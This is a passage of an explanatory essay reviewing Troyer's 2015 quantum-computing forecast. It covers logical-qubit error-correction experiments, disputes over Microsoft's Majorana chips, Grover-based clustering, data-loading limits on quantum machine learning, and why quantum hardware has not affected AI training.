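Two logical qubits interacted within the period Troyer forecast. In work first released in 2024, Microsoft and Quantinuum entangled two logical qubits with an error rate of 0.001%, compared with 0.8% for physical qubits. Troyer presents this 800-fold gain as a highlight of the published paper, but the method combined error correction with error detection, and the gains in the paper's other tests were as low as 11-fold.

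The 2026 experiments are more convincing because their logical qubits had lower error rates than physical qubits even though no runs were discarded. Lavasani and colleagues applied random sequences of Clifford gates to two logical qubits at distance 5. They measured about 7 errors per 100,000 operations, compared with 95 for unprotected qubits. Helios has too few ions to run the test at distance 7. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) encoded two logical qubits in a single block of 20 data qubits and corrected errors while the gates ran. They measured 28 errors per 100,000 operations, about a quarter of the physical rate.

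Counts of more than two logical qubits are hard to compare because research groups use the term to mean very different things. In 2024, a team from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra published a processor with 48 logical qubits. Physics World's *Quantum processor integrates 48 logical qubits* describes it as correcting errors in real time, but according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack*, the 48-qubit code could only detect errors, and the experimenters dropped the affected runs. Ivezic (2026) makes the same point in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* about the 30 logical qubits that the company Infleqtion encoded in 80 atoms.

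Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026) report the highest count, 94, in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*. Their "iceberg" code adds two physical qubits to any even number of logical ones, which is enough to detect one error but not to locate it. They also nested one iceberg code inside another to make a distance-4 code that can correct errors. It encodes 48 logical qubits in 80 physical ones and uses 18 more for the checks.

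| Logical qubits | Team | Distance | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Berthusen and colleagues | 6 | corrected, all runs kept |
| up to 12 | Microsoft and Quantinuum | 4 | corrected and detected |
| 30 | Infleqtion | 2 | only detected |
| 48 | Harvard, MIT and QuEra | 2 | only detected |
| 48 | Dasu and colleagues | 4 | corrected, uncorrectable runs dropped |
| 94 | Dasu and colleagues | 2 | only detected |

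In September 2026 Troyer proposed a stricter term together with Chetan Nayak of Microsoft and John Martinis, who led Google's hardware work until 2020. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, set four conditions:

1. Repeated error correction keeps the qubit alive throughout the computation.
2. The qubit supports a universal set of protected operations, with decoding fast enough for the program to react to measurements.
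3. Its error rate falls predictably as engineers add physical qubits.
4. There is a credible way to build hundreds or thousands of such qubits without making them worse.

The detect-only codes fail the first condition. The distance-4 version of the iceberg code is harder to judge. It showed no logical errors in 5,000 runs for each of two kinds of stored state, but only 62% of runs survived each round of correction. At that rate, less than 1% would be left after ten rounds. Dasu and colleagues reply that larger codes would also discard fewer runs. In their test with four logical qubits, going from distance 2 to distance 4 raised the share of runs kept per round from 94.5% to 97.2%.

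Google's and Quantinuum's best logical qubits do well on the first and third conditions, at least as memories, but neither experiment met the second. Clifford gates are not enough for a universal machine, which also needs a gate such as the T gate. The usual way to perform that gate is to prepare and use up a "magic state", which requires decoding in real time. Lavasani and colleagues list high-quality magic states as the main missing component for their code. A Harvard-led group may be closest to meeting the second condition. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports all the ingredients of universal computation, including error correction below the threshold, on arrays of up to 448 atoms.

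Running whole programs with error correction is harder than demonstrating the separate components. *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026) describes complete algorithms run on two Quantinuum machines, with each logical qubit in a small distance-3 code. Two rounds of correction improved the results, but four could add more errors than they removed. Overall, the encoded programs did not yet beat unencoded ones.

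A clause in the fourth condition allows the number of physical qubits per logical qubit to grow only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the logical error rate. Surface and colour codes need $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, because the code distance $d$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the number of qubits in proportion to $d^2$. Taken literally, the clause rules out both of the codes behind the best evidence for Troyer's first step.

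### How far it is to 500

Troyer did not say in 2015 how reliable the 500 qubits had to be. He and his colleagues now estimate that the least demanding useful computations need 100 or more logical qubits with error rates of about $10^{-10}$, while large chemistry problems or code-breaking need over 1,000 with error rates of $10^{-15}$ or lower. Berthusen and colleagues at Quantinuum expect valuable results at higher error rates, $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$, which their simulations suggest their existing code could reach with somewhat better ion hardware.

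An extrapolation from the colour code gives a rough idea of what 500 qubits at $10^{-10}$ would take. Suppose that the twelvefold suppression continued at larger distances. Starting from $5\times10^{-6}$ at distance 7, four more steps give $2.4\times10^{-10}$, which is not quite enough. The fifth step, to distance 17, gives

$$\frac{5\times10^{-6}}{12^5}\approx2\times10^{-11}.$$

At distance 17, the code uses $(3\cdot17^2+1)/4=217$ data qubits and 216 check qubits for each logical qubit, or 433 in all. Five hundred logical qubits would therefore need about 217,000 physical qubits, roughly 2,200 times as many as Helios has. To reach that number by January 2035, the number of ions would have to double about every nine months.

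The number of physical qubits needed depends heavily on the suppression factor. The same calculation gives distance 19 and 541 physical qubits per logical qubit with the seven- or eightfold suppression from the neural-network decoders. Google's suppression factor of 2.14 raises the distance to 51, which requires about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit and 2.6 million in all. Both ratios fall within Troyer's "hundreds to thousands."

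These figures are for storage alone. In a working computer, the gates, the production of magic states and the routing of qubits usually require more resources than the memory, according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026). Error suppression may also reach a limit. When Google Quantum AI tested a simpler code that protects against one type of error at a time, the error rate stopped falling at about $10^{-10}$ because bursts of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits about once an hour. The team did not know what caused the bursts. Quantinuum's 580,000 rounds at distance 7 are far too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in billions of rounds.

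Better codes could greatly reduce the number of physical qubits needed. Bravyi and Cross (2023) calculated in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory* that 288 physical qubits with error rates of 0.1% could preserve 12 logical ones for nearly a million rounds, while the surface code would need almost 3,000. Their code uses 24 physical qubits per logical one, the same ratio as Magne's 1,200 to 50, though for a much less demanding error rate than $10^{-10}$.

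### Troyer's list of hardware

Superconducting qubits and ion traps, two of the three technologies Troyer called most promising in 2015, produced the best logical qubits described above. He did not mention neutral atoms, which are now a serious competitor. Focused laser beams hold the atoms in place and can rearrange them during a computation. The machine can often detect when an atom has escaped, and an error is easier to correct if its location is known, as *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026) explains. In June 2026, Atom Computing ran several rounds of error correction on a neutral-atom machine, and logical errors fell as it added physical qubits, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026). Troyer's employer chose neutral atoms for Magne.

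Topological qubits have done worst, and physicists still dispute whether anyone has made one. Microsoft's design would store each qubit in several Majorana quasiparticles, a collective behaviour of electrons that theory predicts in very cold superconducting wires. If the built-in protection against local noise worked, physical qubits would be reliable enough that error correction would need far fewer of them.

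In 2021 Microsoft had to retract a major claim, published in *Nature*, after outside experts showed that imperfections in the material could explain the data. When the company announced its Majorana 1 chip in 2025, the physicist Henry Legg attacked the test Microsoft uses to identify topological states. The American Physical Society reported his argument that the outcome depends on the choice of measurements and input parameters. Microsoft's Roman Lutchyn conceded that the test can give false positives but said that they are very unlikely. Kartiek Agarwal of Argonne National Laboratory was less harsh than Legg. In Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip*, he calls it "maybe a bit premature" to speak of a qubit but sees many positive signs.

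Majorana 2 followed in June 2026, using lead instead of aluminium as the superconductor. Microsoft's *The Majorana 2 quantum processor* gives qubit lifetimes of more than 20 seconds, up from between 1 and 12 milliseconds. Microsoft also brought forward its target for "scalable, practical quantum computing" to 2029, Howlett (2026) reports in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*. In July, *Nature* published a formal critique in which Legg argued that the supposed qubit in an earlier Microsoft paper might be noise, according to Scientific American.

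The longer lifetime does not settle the dispute, because a qubit must preserve superpositions as well as the values 0 and 1, and checking this takes two kinds of measurement. The Majorana 2 paper contains only one kind, so its results may show only a very durable ordinary bit. Microsoft does have some outside support from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had earlier chosen it as one of two companies for the final phase of a programme that evaluates quantum computer designs.

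Troyer is now a Microsoft executive with a product to sell, so he is no longer a neutral judge of these developments. Nayak, his co-author on the definition of scalable logical qubits, works on the Majorana chips. In 2026 Troyer wrote that machines reliable enough to advance chemistry and materials science would start to appear "in the next few years", a bolder forecast than the one he gave MIRI. The 2015 forecast does not depend on Majorana qubits, though, since ions, neutral atoms or superconducting circuits could each fulfil it.

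## Which problems quantum computers could speed up, and whether AI is one, 2013 to 2026

More logical qubits would help AI only if some quantum algorithm for learning beat the classical ones. The paper Muehlhauser had mentioned to Troyer, *Quantum speed-up for unsupervised learning*, appeared online in 2012 and in print in 2013. Aïmeur, Brassard and Gambs (2012) use the example of a United Nations statistician who must sort the demographic data of everyone on Earth into groups, and conclude that a quantum computer would help. Nearly all their methods use Grover's algorithm.

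### Grover's algorithm and clustering

Suppose that one of $n$ items is marked, and that the only way to find it is to ask a black box about one item at a time. An ordinary computer needs about $n/2$ questions on average. Grover's algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all the items, in which each has an amplitude of $1/\sqrt n$. (The square of an amplitude is the probability of measuring that item.) It then repeats two steps:

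1. The black box flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude.
2. The computer reflects every amplitude about the average of them all.

The average is still close to $1/\sqrt n$ after the first flip, so the reflection raises the marked item's amplitude from $-1/\sqrt n$ to about $3/\sqrt n$ and barely changes the others. Each early round adds about $2/\sqrt n$ to the marked item's amplitude. After roughly $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt n$ rounds it is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly gives the marked item. This is a quadratic speedup, which for a million items means 785 rounds compared with 500,000 classical questions.

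In the clustering problems, the black box gives the distance between any two of $n$ data points. Quantum algorithms reduce the number of questions needed to cluster the points, but they don't improve the clusters. One method finds the two points farthest apart, attaches every other point to the nearer of them, and repeats the process inside each group. Finding the farthest pair takes about $n^2$ questions classically and about $n$ with a variant of Grover's algorithm. Another method, k-medians, needs the most central point of each group, and a quantum algorithm reduces the number of questions for this from $n^2$ to $n^{1.5}$.

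Aïmeur and colleagues concede that the black box is unrealistic. They also warn against building one from a table of all the distances, because filling in the table takes $n^2$ steps, as many as the whole classical computation.

### Troyer's data-reading argument

Troyer argued that a quantum computer has to read classical data first, so its effort must grow at least in proportion to the amount of data. He also told MIRI that many machine learning problems already have efficient polynomial-time algorithms. He concluded that the field would need better ideas than running classical learning algorithms on quantum hardware.

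The first step is sound for any method that uses all its data. Some methods need only a random sample, but ordinary computers can sample too. The second step is weaker, because "polynomial" can mean $N$ steps, $N^3$ steps or more. If the classical method takes about $N$ steps, a quantum computer has nothing to gain. If it takes $N^2$, then with a million items a millionfold improvement is possible before reading time becomes the limit. The $n^{1.5}$ steps of quantum k-medians are well above Troyer's limit, so his argument does not rule them out.

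A bigger obstacle is reading the data. An ordinary computer copies the data into memory once and then fetches whichever item it needs. Grover's algorithm has to fetch a superposition of all the items in every round, and without special memory, doing this for $n$ stored points takes on the order of $n$ gates. The search for the farthest pair takes about $n$ rounds, so the total is back to $n^2$ and the speedup is lost. K-medians keeps its speedup because each of its rounds already spends $n$ steps adding up distances.

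Quantum random access memory, or QRAM, would fetch a superposition quickly, but the hardware it needs grows in proportion to the data. In *High performance quantum computing or how to program the future quantum computer*, slides from around 2016, Troyer pointed out that special-purpose classical hardware of the same size could search $N$ entries in about $\log N$ time. He concluded that Grover search is useful only if the computer can calculate the database "on the fly", for example by testing candidate solutions to a puzzle against a short formula.

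Other proposals for quantum machine learning promised much more than a quadratic speedup. In 2009 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published a quantum algorithm that solves some systems of $N$ linear equations in time that grows only with $\log N$, which is less time than it takes to read the equations. Aaronson described its limitations in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* in 2015. The equations must be sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero, and the machine must be able to load the input quickly. The user also gets only selected properties of the solution, because reading out all of it would take too long. He still expected the algorithm to "probably find practical uses". Troyer's slides include one, calculating how radio waves scatter off an object. A few curves describe the object's outline, so there is hardly any data to load.

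Aaronson's caution proved justified for machine learning. Hundreds of algorithms followed from the 2009 result, many with claimed exponential speedups. According to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers from 2018 on found classical methods that matched some of them. One of the matched algorithms was for recommending products. The quantum versions had assumed very convenient access to the data, and a classical program with similarly convenient access could estimate the same quantities from a well-chosen random sample.

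Troyer himself suggests using data from quantum experiments, which avoids the loading problem because the data are already quantum states. Huang and colleagues describe a task for which a quantum message is provably much shorter than an ordinary one. The receiver must determine whether a vector with $2^n$ entries lies in a particular subspace or at right angles to it. The sender needs only on the order of $n$ qubits, compared with on the order of $2^n$ bits for an ordinary message. For $n=40$, ignoring constant factors, that is a few dozen qubits instead of a trillion bits. The proof concerns communication rather than a laboratory experiment, and the advantage depends on the question, since there is none for estimating the overlap of two vectors. But the result supports Troyer's view that quantum learning has most to offer when the data don't have to be converted first.

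### From the Google talk to the 2023 analysis

Troyer's answer to MIRI was about how running time grows with the data. Five weeks earlier, he had proposed a more practical test in a talk at Google on 2 December 2014 (video in insideHPC's *High Performance Quantum Computing*, 2015). A useful quantum computer would have to solve, within a limited time such as a year, a problem that no future supercomputer could solve in that time. He had in mind supercomputers beyond exascale ($10^{18}$ operations per second), which did not yet exist. He called finding such an application a formidable challenge. Even chemistry, his main example, would first need much better quantum algorithms.

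In slides from around 2016, Troyer makes fun of a "quantum wishing well" into which people throw hopes such as curing cancer, fighting hunger and realising artificial intelligence. In a 2018 talk, *A quantum future of computation*, he described quantum computers as "special purpose accelerators", good for simulating molecules and materials and for breaking codes. He had not yet given up on quadratic speedups. In *Quantum Computers Software and Hardware Architecture*, Hoefler and Troyer (2018) write that such a speedup "can be very powerful" but requires a much more detailed analysis of resources.

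*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a hypothetical quantum computer with a single classical chip that has as many transistors as Nvidia's A100. The quantum computer, which is far beyond anything in existence, has 10,000 logical qubits, any two of which can interact directly. It performs a gate on all of them at once every 10 microseconds.

If each bit of input costs one gate, the quantum computer reads

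$$\frac{10{,}000\text{ bits}}{10^{-5}\text{ s}}=10^9\text{ bits per second},$$

or 1 gigabit per second. The classical chip reads 10,000 gigabits per second. One terabyte is $8\times10^{12}$ bits, so the quantum computer needs 8,000 seconds, more than two hours, to load it, and the classical chip needs 0.8 seconds.

The second calculation is about speed. Suppose that a quantum algorithm evaluates some function $N$ times where a classical one needs $N^2$ evaluations, and that each evaluation takes $M$ arithmetic operations. If one operation takes $t_q$ on the quantum computer and $t_c$ on the chip, the total times are

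$$T_q=NMt_q,\qquad T_c=N^2Mt_c.$$

The quantum computer wins only if $N$ is larger than $t_q/t_c$. If it must also finish within $10^6$ seconds, just under 12 days, the function can be no more complicated than

$$M\le10^6\,\frac{t_c}{t_q^2}.$$

For 16-bit multiplication, Hoefler and colleagues estimate 10,500 operations per second on the quantum computer and $5.5\times10^{14}$ on a classical chip designed for the task. This gives

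$$M\le10^6\cdot\frac{10{,}500^2}{5.5\times10^{14}}\approx0.2.$$

A function has to contain at least one operation, so the quantum computer cannot outperform a classical one in time. It would catch up after 58 days if each evaluation took one operation, and after 16 years if each took 100. A cubic speedup would allow 45,800 operations per evaluation.

By the same figures, a quantum computer would be slower than a single classical chip at the UN statistician's problem of finding the farthest pair among $n$ people. The quantum computer breaks even when $N$ reaches $t_q/t_c$, or about 52 billion evaluations, but it needs only about $n$ evaluations for this problem, and there are some 8 billion people. With 100 multiplications per distance, and leaving out constant factors and the time to load the census data, the quantum computer would take almost two and a half years and the classical chip four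 and a half months.

Hoefler and colleagues expect their conclusions to survive improvements of several orders of magnitude in quantum hardware. For quadratic speedups, this depends on the classical hardware used for comparison. Because $t_q$ is squared in the formula, a quantum computer 100 times faster would raise the limit from 0.2 operations per evaluation to 2,000, which is enough for some real functions. But that limit assumes a single classical chip, and using 10,000 chips would cancel the gain. A function whose steps must run one after another would also favour the quantum computer, since the classical chip gets its speed from running many operations at once. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that such a function could contain several thousand operations, but call the scenario extremely unrealistic.

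Their verdicts on particular problems follow from the two calculations:

| Problem | Known quantum speedup | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, materials, quantum physics | exponential | most promising |
| Code-breaking with Shor's algorithm | exponential | promising |
| Linear equations | exponential if highly structured | lost if the equations come from memory |
| Database search | quadratic | speedup unlikely |
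| Many methods of training machine learning models | quadratic | no advantage in the foreseeable future |
| Protein folding with Grover's algorithm | quadratic | no advantage in the foreseeable future |
| Turbulence, weather and climate | quadratic | no advantage in the foreseeable future |

The promising problems, such as simulating a molecule or factoring a number, have inputs that take only a few lines to describe but require an enormous computation. Aaronson had picked the same two in 2015, with quantum simulation as the safest bet and factoring second. Factoring can be used to break codes, but Troyer notes in his slides that this use is limited because people can switch to encryption that resists quantum computers.

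All three of the 2023 paper's authors had worked for Microsoft, which benefits if quantum computers have many uses. This makes the paper's negative conclusions more credible than its positive ones.

### A quantum computer with less memory

The strongest challenge to Troyer's view of classical data came in April 2026 from a group at Google, Caltech, MIT and the company Oratomic. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) accept that reading $N$ items takes time of order $N$, but prove that a quantum computer can process the data with exponentially less memory than a classical one.

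Their method, quantum oracle sketching, builds the black box from a stream of random samples. With 1,000 items, each labelled 0 or 1, and 100,000 samples, each item turns up about 100 times. Whenever an item labelled 1 appears, the computer rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by $\pi/100$ and discards the sample, so it never stores the list. A hundred rotations add up to $\pi$, which reverses the amplitude's sign, just as the black box does in Grover's algorithm.

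Each use of the black box requires a fresh set of samples, and a program that uses it $Q$ times also needs each copy to be $Q$ times more accurate, so the number of samples grows as $NQ^2$. Grover's algorithm uses the black box about $\sqrt N$ times, which would take $N^2$ samples, so the method doesn't help with Aïmeur's clustering. The method suits algorithms that use the black box only a few times, such as those for linear equations.

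In the classification theorem, a computer must learn to label $N$ items as positive or negative from their $D$ features, such as film reviews from the words in them. A quantum computer can do this with $N$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and memory that grows only as a power of $\log D$. No classical computer can do it with the same number of samples if its memory grows as $D^{0.99}$ or more slowly. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

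It uses specially constructed data sets, though, and shows only that no low-memory classical method works on every data set that meets the theorem's conditions. Real reviews may be easier for classical methods, so Zhao and colleagues also tested film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and gene activity in blood cells. For the same accuracy, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, about four orders of magnitude less memory than the classical streaming methods they tried and six less than methods that store the data. They predicted the quantum circuits' accuracy from the proofs instead of simulating the full circuits, and they allowed every method as many samples and as much time as it needed.

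The ratios are less impressive in absolute terms. A million times 60 is 60 million stored numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, less memory than any phone has. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory for the data has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. They expect the advantage to matter for larger problems, where a few hundred logical qubits might outperform enormous classical systems.

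Larger problems also take a quantum computer longer to read. A server with a terabyte of memory can hold 250 billion four-byte numbers, so a system of 250 billion linear equations would start to strain it. For a system that size, the quantum computer in the 2023 analysis would need a month to read 250 billion samples one after another, even at one gate per sample. Zhao and colleagues hope to process many samples in parallel, which could greatly shorten this time.

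One gate per sample is also very optimistic. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, compiled a small DNA-matching problem for nine qubits and got about a million two-qubit gates for 1,024 samples, or about 1,000 per sample. At that rate, the task would take 80 years instead of a month. Better compilation would reduce the gate count, and merging repeated samples already cut it to 398,000 in the best case. In a larger simulated test, the method matched 99% of DNA sequences correctly with only half as many samples as there were fragments. But the quantum state has to survive until all the data has arrived, which Markidis judges impractical on current machines. Preparing the circuits in advance would avoid the wait but lose the guaranteed memory advantage.

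In a second, more theoretical reply, *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) observe that the proof by Zhao and colleagues requires samples to arrive in blocks with a particular structure. They prove that a quantum computer needs exponentially less memory than a classical one when the data arrive in completely random order, but for a problem from coding theory, not machine learning. OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra produced the first sketch of their proof that classical computers need so much memory.

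### Quantum hardware and the pace of AI

None of this has affected how companies build AI. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing. Its made-up sample entries list only conventional chips: Nvidia's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2.

Troyer's data-reading argument does not explain why, because training a large model is mostly computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 at under $10^{26}$ operations. If the training data came to 100 terabytes, the hypothetical quantum computer of 2023 could read them once in nine days. But at 10,500 multiplications per second, it would take 300 trillion years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. To be useful, it would need a completely different training method with far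 more than a quadratic speedup, and nobody has found one. This is close to what Troyer meant by "better ideas".

Forecasters who extrapolate from classical chips have had reason to change their dates for AI because of better algorithms for those chips, but not because of quantum computers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do, although he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Five years at that rate would reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of nearly 8,000, and a forecast based only on the price of chips would miss that entire reduction.
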